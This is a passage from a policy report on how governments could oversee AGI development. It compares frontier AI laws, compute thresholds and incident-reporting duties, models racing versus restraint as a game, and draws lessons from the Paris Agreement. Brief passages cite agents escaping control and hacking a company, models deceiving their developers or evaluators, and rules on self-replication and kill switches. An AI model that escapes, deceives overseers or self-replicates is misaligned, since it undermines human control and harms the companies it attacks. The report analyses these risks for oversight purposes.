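The US may try something between voluntary promises and a regulator. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows the model because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, from 2017 to 2020. In American finance, a self-regulatory body writes rules for stockbrokers and can expel them, but the law requires brokers who deal with the public to join, and the SEC must approve the rules. Without those two requirements, an AI version would be a trade association, and the developer most in need of discipline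 could leave.

If a government can get only one new power through parliament, it should probably be the power to order a temporary halt to a training run or release. Officials can often obtain documents by asking, and they can fine a company after harm has occurred, but a halt must come before the harm to prevent it. Each halt should expire after a short fixed period unless a court or minister renews it, so that an official can act on incomplete evidence without destroying a company by mistake.

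### Secret and commercial information

A national AGI body that relies on published material will always learn of developments late. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the blog of the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh argues that a significant share of AGI development already happens in secret. A government that does not arrange oversight soon may therefore lose track of where the frontier is. The body needs companies' internal test results and incident logs, access to unreleased models, and intelligence about foreign projects.

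Holding all that information makes the office a target for spies. It can also make the office less useful abroad. A White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, calls for classified benchmarking of AI models. It makes sense to classify a test of whether a model can break into military networks, because the questions would help an attacker. But allies can't act on results they aren't cleared to read. Other bodies could copy the arrangement in the Pentagon committee's statute, under which the report is unclassified and the secret details go in an annex.

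Companies also have to believe that reporting a problem will not ruin them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests secure channels through which developers can report incidents and worrying behaviour "without fear of unclear or punitive responses". American aviation solved a similar problem in 1976 by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect their confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator. For AI, this would work best for near misses. A developer whose system has attacked a hospital should still be investigated, even if the developer reported the attack.

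### Staff and budget

Pay is an obvious obstacle to recruiting AI specialists. Marsh notes that federal salaries, even under special hiring rules, are low compared with what these specialists can earn elsewhere, including at non-profits. He also expects loyalty tests and too many layers of management to put people off. His remedies include a reserve corps for the government to call on, and secondments in which the specialist's usual employer keeps paying most of the salary. Secondment saves the government money, but specialists paid by a developer should not test that developer's models.

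The Pentagon committee has a mandate, but its statute provides no dedicated staff or money. Basumallik and colleagues think its very busy members may hand the work to subordinates with less authority, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the awkward disagreements.

Some hiring is under way elsewhere in the US government. The same executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the personnel office 60 days to expand a programme that recruits cybersecurity specialists. They would be useful in an incident, but testing whether a model deceives its evaluators requires different skills.

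Staffing one emergency desk day and night takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and fall ill. That is half of a ten-person unit, so small countries should share a duty room with their cybersecurity agency.

Marsh admits that adding talent could backfire, because a more competent executive branch would also be better at seizing control of the AI industry. He considers this a minor risk in the United States. The risk is a better reason for strong oversight than for keeping officials ignorant.

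### Independence and reporting to parliament

The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, which makes it quick. But if its experts reach a conclusion these two don't welcome, no one else is certain to read it.

Marsh proposes a joint select committee of Congress on AGI, a small group from both houses that would spend two years investigating what the laboratories are doing and how the country should prepare. It would have its own staff, access to confidential information and the power to compel testimony from company heads. He argues that the existing committees are too large and too busy, and that a body of people with different views is a useful check on concentrated power. But by his own account, very few members of Congress understand the subject yet, so the committee's success would depend heavily on who was appointed.

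Less ambitious oversight can help too. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon to brief congressional staff within 60 days on its plans for the steering committee. Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or a few members of Congress could keep the committee among the department's priorities. They also point to a flaw in its timetable, which sets no deliverables for the eleven months that remain after the January report. Another section of the same defence act handles this better by requiring a team that assesses the Pentagon's AI models to brief Congress within 30 days of reaching certain milestones.

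A statute could give the head of a new body a fixed term and let it publish its technical findings without a minister's permission. Ministers would still control policy, and parliament would find out when they had ignored a warning.

### Measures that pay off on any timeline

A government setting up such a body does not know if AGI is two years away or twenty. "No-regrets" measures are worth taking in either case, and ideally even if AGI never arrives. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI at RAND, an American research institute, treats these measures as a research question. A common finding of its work is that the tools and plans for a crisis must be ready long before it starts.

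The Federation of American Scientists brought about 80 people from government, industry and research to the US Capitol in September 2025 to discuss what such measures might be. They disagreed about timelines, but many argued that the uncertainty was itself a reason to prepare. From the discussion the Federation drew up six options:

- definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, with observable warning signs
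- government capacity to test models
- wargames and emergency plans
- information-sharing with developers
- the coordination hub
- closer work with allies

Participants do not necessarily endorse any of the items on the list, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, funded the project. The list is therefore best read as a set of reasonable suggestions.

Most of them pass the test. Even if nobody ever calls an incident line about AGI, people can still use it to report ordinary AI-assisted hacking. A wargame takes a few days of officials' time, and the first one usually reveals an embarrassing problem, such as two ministries each thinking the other was in charge. Testers who can evaluate a frontier model can also evaluate a chatbot that the health ministry wants to buy.

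Other popular measures fail the test. Marsh is unsure whether export controls on chips are good on balance. Widening America's lead could push China towards a deal, but it could also make the United States less interested in one. A government might regret export controls even if it forecast the technology correctly.

No-regrets planning is limited because it favours measures that nobody strongly opposes. The Federation's six options include no licence and no power to halt a training run, so a government could carry out all six and still have no official with the authority to stop a developer when it mattered. Licensing and halting powers have a real drawback if AGI is far off, because they may slow useful products. Legislators can reduce this risk by passing the powers early but allowing their use only once a system shows specified capabilities.

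### What other governments need from it

Foreign governments need a named contact point, reports of incidents that could affect them, test results, and negotiators with technical help. None of the six cases clearly supplies all of these.

The cheapest option is a contact point, an office with a published number, someone on duty who may speak for the government, and a list of people to call at any hour. In the United States, the Force would be the natural candidate, and the new incident channel with China will need an American contact. But Trump's announcement concerned domestic contacts. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Vinh Nguyen, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, does include dialogue with China among his priorities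 for the Force, according to Daws.

The EU is best placed to supply incident reports, because the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The United States has far more to report but no equivalent federal requirement. Hindustan Times reports that the Force's charter proposes examining whether laboratories should have to notify the government of breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office, but that office does not represent the United States abroad, so foreign governments would still depend on the federal government for reports.

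Britain can already supply test results, as its July report on misbehaving agents showed, but it depends on companies for access to models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, also tests models by agreement with their developers. South Korea's institute can take part in joint tests. In China, the association that talks to foreign institutes cannot make companies hand anything over, and the regulator that can was set up to control online content. A foreign institute that wanted a Chinese developer's results would probably need the cooperation of both.

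Technical support for negotiators is harder to judge from outside. Britain and the EU have enough testers to send some with a delegation. If the Pentagon committee meets its deadline, it will have forecasts and an assessment of rivals' capabilities by early 2027. American negotiators would want both, but the committee's statute does not require it to consider any agreement with those rivals. Marsh wants the US government to start planning now for a narrow deal that each side can verify, because the number of chips to track grows with every year of delay.

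### Promoting national leadership while negotiating restraint

The Force's first stated aim is to keep America in the lead. If another government proposed a limit on training, the Force's leaders might have to advise the president on whether to accept it, even though it would make their own main task harder. Clayton would dispute that the two aims conflict. "The risk of not being first is high," he told *The Wall Street Journal*, adding that being first would make it easier to address the risks. He has a point, since a country with the most capable systems is likely to meet new dangers early and has more to offer in a negotiation. But the same argument supports moving faster when rivals are close behind and keeping the advantage when they aren't, so it gives a leader no basis for deciding when to stop.

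The Pentagon has the same problem more acutely. In a January 2026 memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". His deputy co-chairs the committee that must now write guardrails for AGI. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sits on that committee because of his office and also helps lead the Force.

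Governments outside the United States also give one body the job of both promoting and regulating AI. The EU's AI Office supports and regulates European AI companies, and South Korea's science ministry promotes the AI industry and regulates its safety. There are decent reasons to combine the two roles. One office can weigh both sides of a decision, and small governments may not have enough specialists to staff two. Industry and parliament may also trust a negotiator more if they know that person cares about the national economy.

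Governments have separated the promotion of a technology from its regulation before, usually after coming to regret combining them. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, requires an "effective separation" between a country's nuclear regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy. Japan was a party, yet its nuclear safety agency remained inside the industry ministry until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. A future AI treaty could include a similar clause, but it would need to specify who appoints the regulator and who funds it.

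A government can also create a separate agency for negotiation. From 1961 to 1999 the United States had an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, separate from the Pentagon and the State Department. It often lost arguments inside the government, but the president at least heard them. An AI version could be very small, perhaps a chief negotiator with a technical staff and the right to write directly to the head of government.

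A state that can afford only one office can still set up a separate safety unit within it. The unit would have its own head, its own budget line and a duty to send parliament its assessment of any proposed limit before ministers decide. It would not be independent, but ministers would find it harder to claim later that they had not been informed.

In the United States, moving the safety advice to the Commerce Department's testing center would not by itself solve the problem, because in 2025 the department gave that center the job of guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. A separate negotiator reporting to both the president and Congress would be a better remedy, though this administration has shown no interest in one.

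## Finding where national plans conflict

A negotiator judging a proposed limit needs to know what other governments already plan and where those plans would conflict with it. Direct contradictions, where obeying one country's rule means breaking another's, seem fairly rare so far. More often, two governments mean different things by the same word, or each relies on information that neither collects. Readers comparing two strategies can easily miss these problems because most AI strategies use similar language.

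### A procedure for comparing plans

Planners should compare individual provisions instead of whole documents. For each pair of countries, they should copy out the exact wording of each plan on six subjects and ask the same question about both texts.

| Subject | Question | Typical conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | What would this government give up to reach its goal? | One plan needs a lead that another is meant to prevent |
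| Definitions | What would a tester measure to decide if the rule applies? | One word covers different systems |
| Scope | Which developers and state projects are exempt? | A model is regulated in one country and ignored in the next |
| Duties | Who must do what, and what happens if they don't? | A test that satisfies one regulator is useless to another |
| Secrecy | Which foreign bodies may lawfully see the results? | One plan relies on reports that another keeps at home |
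| Timing | When does the duty start, and how long is the deadline? | A warning arrives after the partner needed it |

The planners note beside each entry whether the text is binding law, official advice or an unpassed bill. They write "none" only after a proper search, and "unknown" where they could not search, as will be the case for most military entries.

Then they take a specific model or incident and work out what each country's rules would require. If a company cannot obey both rules, a legislature has to change one of them. If it can obey both by following the stricter one, the difference costs money, but resolving it can wait. If neither rule covers a case that worries both governments, they have found a gap. Gaps deserve the most attention because companies seldom complain about missing rules, as they do about contradictory ones.

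### Plans to win, to spread and to restrain

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the US president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, is one of the bluntest plans to win the AGI race. It proposes several parallel AGI programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. One would run in a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, under a general's command. The memo also recommends that the National Security Council prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals turn against the United States. This is only advice, but President Trump and his Super Intelligence Force also make staying ahead their priority.

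Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, judging from public information, thought AGI mattered less in Chinese strategy than in Silicon Valley. They pointed to China's "AI Plus" strategy, which puts AI into existing industries such as manufacturing and healthcare. For that purpose, a cheap model that is good enough and can be widely deployed may be more useful than the best model.

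The Special Competitive Studies Project describes a more ambitious China, where two Beijing institutes openly pursue AGI and the president wants the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Both accounts could be right, since a country can fund two AGI institutes while putting most of its effort into factories and hospitals. But both are American interpretations, so a planner should check them against Chinese budgets and regulations before relying on either.

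Misreading China's aims could be dangerous. The memo recommends strict export controls on AGI technology, including hardware designs. Many of the chips that train frontier models can also run ordinary ones, so controls that covered chips would slow AI Plus as well as any Chinese AGI project. Beijing could reasonably see the controls as an attack on its economy. The roundtable described this kind of danger as escalation over AI, in which states take destabilising steps to gain an advantage or hold back a rival. It also discussed escalation through AI, in which systems used in hacking or military decisions start a conflict that nobody intended.

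The EU's rules for general-purpose models are probably the closest to a safety-led plan, although the EU also promotes its own AI industry. Its aims differ from the American and Chinese ones. Suppose tests show that a new model gives serious help with biological weapons, and a foreign rival is two weeks from releasing something similar. The European Commission and China's internet regulator could keep the model off their markets. No American federal AI office could stop the release, and an official whose first aim is to stay ahead has a reason not to ask for a delay. This conflict comes from the governments' different aims, so better drafting would not resolve it.

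### Thresholds in the EU and three American states

Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, seventeen define general-purpose AI or a subtype such as generative AI. Fifteen of these use a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both to decide which models their rules cover. Only the EU and South Korea add a compute threshold. Differing thresholds are easier to reconcile than differing descriptions, since governments at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP can negotiate a figure in between. Negotiators have no figure to adjust when one rule covers AI that generates images and text and another covers AI that is "advanced".

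The United States has no federal threshold of this kind, so the best American comparison is with state laws, which the federal government may yet try to override. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm alert, the laws in California, New York and Illinois all apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

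| Law | Training computation | Further test | First incident report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | Developer can contest the presumption; regulator can designate other models | "Without undue delay" |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test | No duty in the act |
| California | Above 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | 15 days |
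| New York | Above 10²⁶ | As in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Above 10²⁶ | As in California | 72 hours, in an earlier text of the bill |

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it in Paris and New York. That is three times the EU's threshold and 30 per cent of New York's. EU regulators presume that the model poses systemic risk, so the company must run adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to comply until it succeeds. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the model doesn't count as a frontier model, so the company has no obligations for it. The company can easily obey both laws, but if the model causes harm in New York, the regulator most likely to have seen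 its test results is the EU's AI Office.

Now suppose the company improves the model with another 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. New York counts later training towards the total, which is now 1.1 × 10²⁶. The company then has to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using the model internally. In South Korea, the same model could still be exempt, because the rules there apply only to models that meet all three conditions.

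The revenue test leaves a different gap. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing could train a model at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and still avoid New York's heavier duties. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it would not need a safety framework. New York's original law would probably have covered this start-up. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the earlier version applied to any company that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. New York changed this test to match California's rule. The EU threshold has no revenue test.

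AI laws often exempt government projects. The New York State Senate's text leaves "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk, and South Korea's act does not apply to AI built and used solely for national defence. A comparison of these laws would therefore miss any conflict between military AGI projects.

### Why computation is a weakening measure

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers very few models today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be well behind the best systems by then, but their developers will have to do the same paperwork as the developers of the best systems. South Korea's requirement that a model be state of the art would exclude older models, but someone has to decide every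 year which models still qualify.

The threshold also misses capable models, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below even the EU's threshold. A smaller developer could then train a model as capable as today's leading models without reaching the level at which any of these laws presumes a model is dangerous.

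Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers and keep much of the larger model's skill with a fraction of the computation. Others let a model work longer on each question after release, which improves its answers without adding to the computation used in training.

Raising the computation threshold to exempt old models would also exempt more of the efficient new ones, and lowering it would burden hundreds of harmless ones. Governments would do better to use computation only to decide which developers must notify them, and use capability tests to decide which models need stricter rules. Computation is still useful for notification because a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

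### Duties, secrecy and deadlines

Even if governments agreed on which models to regulate, they would still differ over what developers must do. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In the earlier bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has followed the act and its own safety framework. An EU adversarial test checks how the model behaves. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit even if its model was dangerous, so neither check can replace the other.

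The New York act and the Illinois bill both let a developer satisfy incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal law. Neither extends this to foreign law, so a company that had already reported an incident to the EU's AI Office would have to report it again in each state. A clause recognising equivalent foreign reports would be a simple fix, and a national government could add one to its own law without waiting for a treaty.

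A more serious problem is that the July attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable under New York's law, even if the law had been in force. It takes effect only in January 2027. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A group of agents could therefore escape and hack another company without triggering a report if they hurt no one. By contrast, the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which Schwab and colleagues used, includes serious harm to property and sets no minimum sum.

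A foreign government may never learn of an incident, even a reportable one. New York officials may pass reports to "other governmental entities", but the act does not specify whether these include foreign ones. The Illinois General Assembly's text lists the permitted recipients as the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York will also publish an annual summary from January 2028, but it will anonymise and combine the incidents. A foreign ministry relying on that summary could learn of a dangerous failure almost a year late and not know whose model had failed.

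A plan can also conflict with itself over secrecy. The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo recommends both tight controls on AGI source code and training data and joint research and information sharing with other countries. Officials could do both if the plan stated which test results allies may see. Otherwise, security officials will probably refuse to share them by default.

Mismatched deadlines for reporting incidents look like the easiest conflict to fix, because a company can meet them all by working to the shortest. California allows 15 days by default, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes, while New York allows 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. India's computer emergency team requires reports of some AI-assisted attacks within six hours. However, a short deadline has no effect if an event falls outside the rule's definition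 of an incident.

State laws also start at different times. California's is already in force, and enforcement in New York begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois's law starts the same month, but its audits don't begin until January 2028. A partner country that needs independent audit reports before then will have to get them elsewhere.

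### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across twenty jurisdictions. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts and recorded provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

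A law or policy qualified if it defined its subject as general-purpose AI or a recognised subtype, or if its provisions dealt with a risk specific to such AI. Loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks. General AI laws did not qualify, even those that would often apply to a chatbot.

The final dataset contains 587 records, of which 382 are provisions and 205 are confirmed absences. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are binding and in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Ten jurisdictions have none of their own, including France and Germany, where the EU's rules apply directly.

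Incident reporting has the fewest provisions, at 27, and only three of them set both a deadline and a penalty. Testing has 136, but only six are binding, and most let organisations test their own systems. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. An international ban on dangerous capabilities will be harder to draft because few countries have a domestic version to offer. The existing rules on loss of control also differ. An Emirati ethics text rules out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and a framework in the Australian state of New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch.

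South Africa was the only jurisdiction with no qualifying provision. The government withdrew its one candidate, a draft national AI policy, in April 2026. The researchers had searched South Africa's statutes, guidance and strategies and asked an expert to check, so the absence is a finding, not missing data. Other South African laws, such as data protection rules, can still apply to AI. With no specific provision to contradict or rely on, South Africa would have to create its reporting duty from scratch, but it could copy a partner's definitions exactly.

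The mapping is more useful for finding the relevant laws than for replacing them, because the working paper contradicts itself in places. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas according to the abstract, but fifteen according to the conclusion. The difference may be due to Taiwan, which has testing provisions in the summary table but none in the text. Also according to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding evaluation duty for model developers, but the findings include one in South Korea.

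The sample also leaves out the United States, China and all military rules, so it misses the biggest conflicts between national aims. Because the researchers based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, the EU was likely to look complete. Legal form can also mislead. Japan has no binding law in the sample, but an expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

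### Why matching plans can still fail

Two plans could agree on all six subjects and still collapse if each government expects to gain by cheating. A simple game shows when that happens. Its numbers are made up for illustration.

States A and B each choose whether to restrain their AGI projects or race. Each pair of payoffs gives A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
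| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

Suppose a state that races alone can be caught, through inspections or intelligence. If it is caught, it gets 1 instead of 4, perhaps because the other state starts racing too. If the probability of detection is p, the average payoff from cheating is 4(1 − p) + 1p, or 4 − 3p. Restraint, which is worth 3, is at least as good as cheating when p is at least one third. At a 25 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worth 3.25 and the deal fails, but at 50 per cent it is worth 2.5 and the deal can hold. Detection can therefore be far from certain and still deter cheating, as long as the penalty is actually imposed.

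Detection alone does not guarantee restraint, because a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, a state does better by holding back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will also hold back.

The result also changes if racing endangers the racer, for example because a hurried project is more likely to lose control of its own system. This danger might lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. Ignoring detection, if B restrains, A then gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by racing. If B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Each state should restrain if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

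However, both governments have to believe in the danger. If A values racing alone at 2 but B still values it at 4, B will race whatever A does, and A will do better by racing too. Planners should therefore compare aims before they compare thresholds. The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo promises "dominance for the next century", which implies a payoff for winning alone far above 3. Restraining a government that believes this will require either much better detection or persuading it of the risks to itself.

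The game leaves out several complications. It treats states as the players, but several participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable thought that competition between companies creates most of the pressure and governments mainly respond to it. A government might sincerely choose restraint and then fail to impose it on its own developers. If China cares more about spreading AI than about reaching AGI first, its payoffs will differ from America's. Real governments can also race to a limited degree, change their minds later or mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret project. If a short lead in AGI proved permanent, detecting cheating afterwards would be useless. The game also excludes countries without a frontier developer, although they would share the damage from a race and might help to detect one.

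## Reviewing self-written national plans, as under the Paris Agreement

The loosest way to connect national plans is what diplomats call pledge and review. Governments do not have to change their aims before they join. Each state writes its own plan in a common format, reports on its progress, and revises the plan after all the states have examined the results together. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is by far the largest example, and it has run long enough to give a fair idea of what the method can do.

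### Why states abandoned negotiated targets

The Paris Agreement came after a stricter system, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Under Kyoto, each rich country negotiated a binding target for its average emissions over 2008 to 2012. The target for the United States, for example, was 7 per cent below 1990 levels. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

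That exemption kept the United States from ratifying the treaty. Five months before Kyoto, the Senate had voted 95–0 against signing any climate treaty that set new limits for rich countries alone. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate. Canada ratified it, fell far behind its target and announced in 2011 that it was leaving. The penalty also had an obvious flaw, since it only affected countries that accepted a target for the next period, and Japan and Russia declined to accept one.

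Most countries that kept their targets met them, although in eastern Europe much of the fall in emissions came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry. But the countries that kept targets produced a shrinking share of the world's emissions. After the Copenhagen summit of 2009 failed to produce a binding successor, negotiators moved towards plans that each country would write for itself. A former co-chair of the talks recalls introducing the decisive text at Warsaw in 2013, in an account published by the environmental research institute IIED (2021). The co-chair doubts that the idea would have survived if chairs had been allowed to propose text only when governments asked for it.

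### The machinery, article by article

Article 4 legally binds each party to file a plan, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years and to pursue domestic measures towards the plan's target. But each government picks its own target and breaks no rule by missing it. The article also states that each new plan "will" go further than the last. This is closer to a strong expectation than a clear legal duty, because the drafters avoided the word "shall".

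The same article of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* requires governments to supply the information that others need to understand their plans. A promise to cut emissions by 30 per cent means little until the government names the base year, the gases and the sectors. States have agreed on much of this information, but not on the features that every plan must have. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that states failed again to agree on these features at the COP31 summit in Antalya in November 2026 and postponed the item to the next session.

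Under Article 13, governments report every two years on their emissions and what they have done to carry out their plans, and outside experts review the reports. The Agreement requires these experts to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". The first reports were due at the end of 2024. By late October 2026, 137 parties had filed one, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). The UN's summary of them, though, covers progress from 2020 to 2022.

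Under Article 14, the parties hold a global stocktake every five years to assess their collective progress, not to grade individual states. The first one ended in December 2023, and WAM reports that 90 per cent of the parties that later filed plans said the stocktake had informed those plans. This figure is self-reported and does not measure whether any target changed.

Article 15 creates a compliance committee of twelve experts. The committee can open a case on its own initiative when a government fails to file a plan or report. It can then talk to the government, suggest a remedy and publish its findings, but it cannot impose penalties or rule on whether a target is high enough.

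### Late plans and modest cuts

Governments were supposed to file their latest plans by 10 February 2025. About 95 per cent missed the deadline, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on that year's assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). By the end of September, 64 parties had filed or announced a plan. UNDP, the UN's development agency, counted 128 by the end of December, including 53 that arrived in November, around the COP30 summit in Brazil. Leaders evidently paid more attention to the summit, where they would have to appear in public, than to the official deadline.

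By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had filed national plans, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that the Antalya summit never adopted. About 30 of the 194 parties still in the Paris Agreement had not filed one, 21 months after the deadline.

Projections of warming by 2100 give a rough measure of the results. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from UNEP's own assessment, *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Those for 2026 come from Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026), a Brazilian article on the report's successor.

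| UNEP report | Current policies continue | Governments keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6–2.7°C |

The Antalya draft declared that the Paris Agreement "is working" because some projections before 2015 had pointed to more than 4°C of warming and the figure is now around 2.6°C. But the 2.6°C figure assumes that every government keeps its promises. The projection for current policies, 2.8°C, is a fairer comparison, and the draft's 4°C baseline comes from the higher of the old projections. The improvement is still large, but projected warming remains well above the Agreement's goal of staying "well below" 2°C.

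The UN's October 2026 summary of national climate plans found that they would cut emissions by 6 per cent between 2019 and 2035, or 9 per cent if governments also meet targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. Holding warming below 2°C would require a 37 per cent cut, according to The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Before the Paris Agreement, however, the UN expected emissions to rise by 20 to 48 per cent by 2035, according to GreenTech Lead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035*.

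The plans have also not become much more ambitious with each round. The International Energy Agency found in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) that the new plans imply yearly cuts no faster than the old ones did. Russia and Turkey filed targets that looked weaker than what their existing policies would achieve, according to The Nation's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). A government's new target can therefore be stronger than its last one and still require less than its existing policies would deliver.

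### What the agreement caused and what cheap solar caused

It is almost certain that, without the Paris Agreement, very few of those 163 governments would have written a plan in a comparable format, and the 137 that reported on their plans would not have done so. It is much harder to estimate how many tonnes of emissions the agreement prevented.

Technology clearly contributed a lot. Since 2015, solar power has grown seven times faster than forecasters expected, and total renewable capacity three times faster, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). Solar panels were already getting much cheaper before the Paris Agreement, largely because of German subsidies from 2000 onwards and Chinese factories.

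Government policy also mattered. UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. These cuts don't prove that the Paris Agreement works, because a government may subsidise solar power to clean up its cities or help its manufacturers. Comparing emissions growth before and after the agreement doesn't prove it either. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent from 2016, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports, but China's building boom also slowed in the later period.

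The pledges and the falling price of solar panels probably reinforced each other. Pledges gave investors some confidence that demand would last, a bigger market made panels cheaper, and cheaper panels made the next pledge easier to keep. No one can measure how much each contributed, because there is no comparable decade without the Paris Agreement.

Technical progress would mostly undermine pledges on AGI, because better training methods make it cheaper to build a dangerous model and more tempting to break a pledge. Climate pledges benefit from progress in solar power, which makes it cheaper to cut emissions. The closest equivalent for AGI would be a safety technique that also made models more useful, so that companies adopted it without being told to.

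### The American withdrawal

In December 2024 the Biden administration pledged to cut American emissions by at least 61 per cent from 2005 levels by 2035. A month later President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Agreement for the second time, and the exit took effect in January 2026. His administration was still working to withdraw from other UN climate work that October, and told UNEP that it did not endorse the 2026 report's conclusions.

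The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that UNEP blamed the U.S. withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, along with revised data on past emissions, for the worse 2026 projection under countries' pledges. The domestic changes behind the withdrawal affect the climate more than the withdrawal itself. Último Segundo reports that retreats by large economies, including the United States, added about 1.5 billion tonnes to projected emissions in 2035 and perhaps 0.1 to 0.2°C to projected warming.

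The US exit from the Paris Agreement made one indicator look better. The gap between what governments promise and what their policies will achieve narrowed in 2026, largely because UNEP had dropped the American pledge from the calculation, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). A review of AGI plans would need to keep including states that leave, or each departure would make the world seem safer.

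Still, most other parties kept filing plans after the United States, the world's largest economy, left. Kyoto's system of negotiated targets might not have survived such a departure.

### A common format for AGI plans

States have not agreed on a common format for AGI plans. A workable first version could have five headings, each with something reviewers can count or look up.

| Heading | What the plan states | What reviewers check |
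|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The computation or capability at which duties begin, and which projects are exempt | How many models are above the line |
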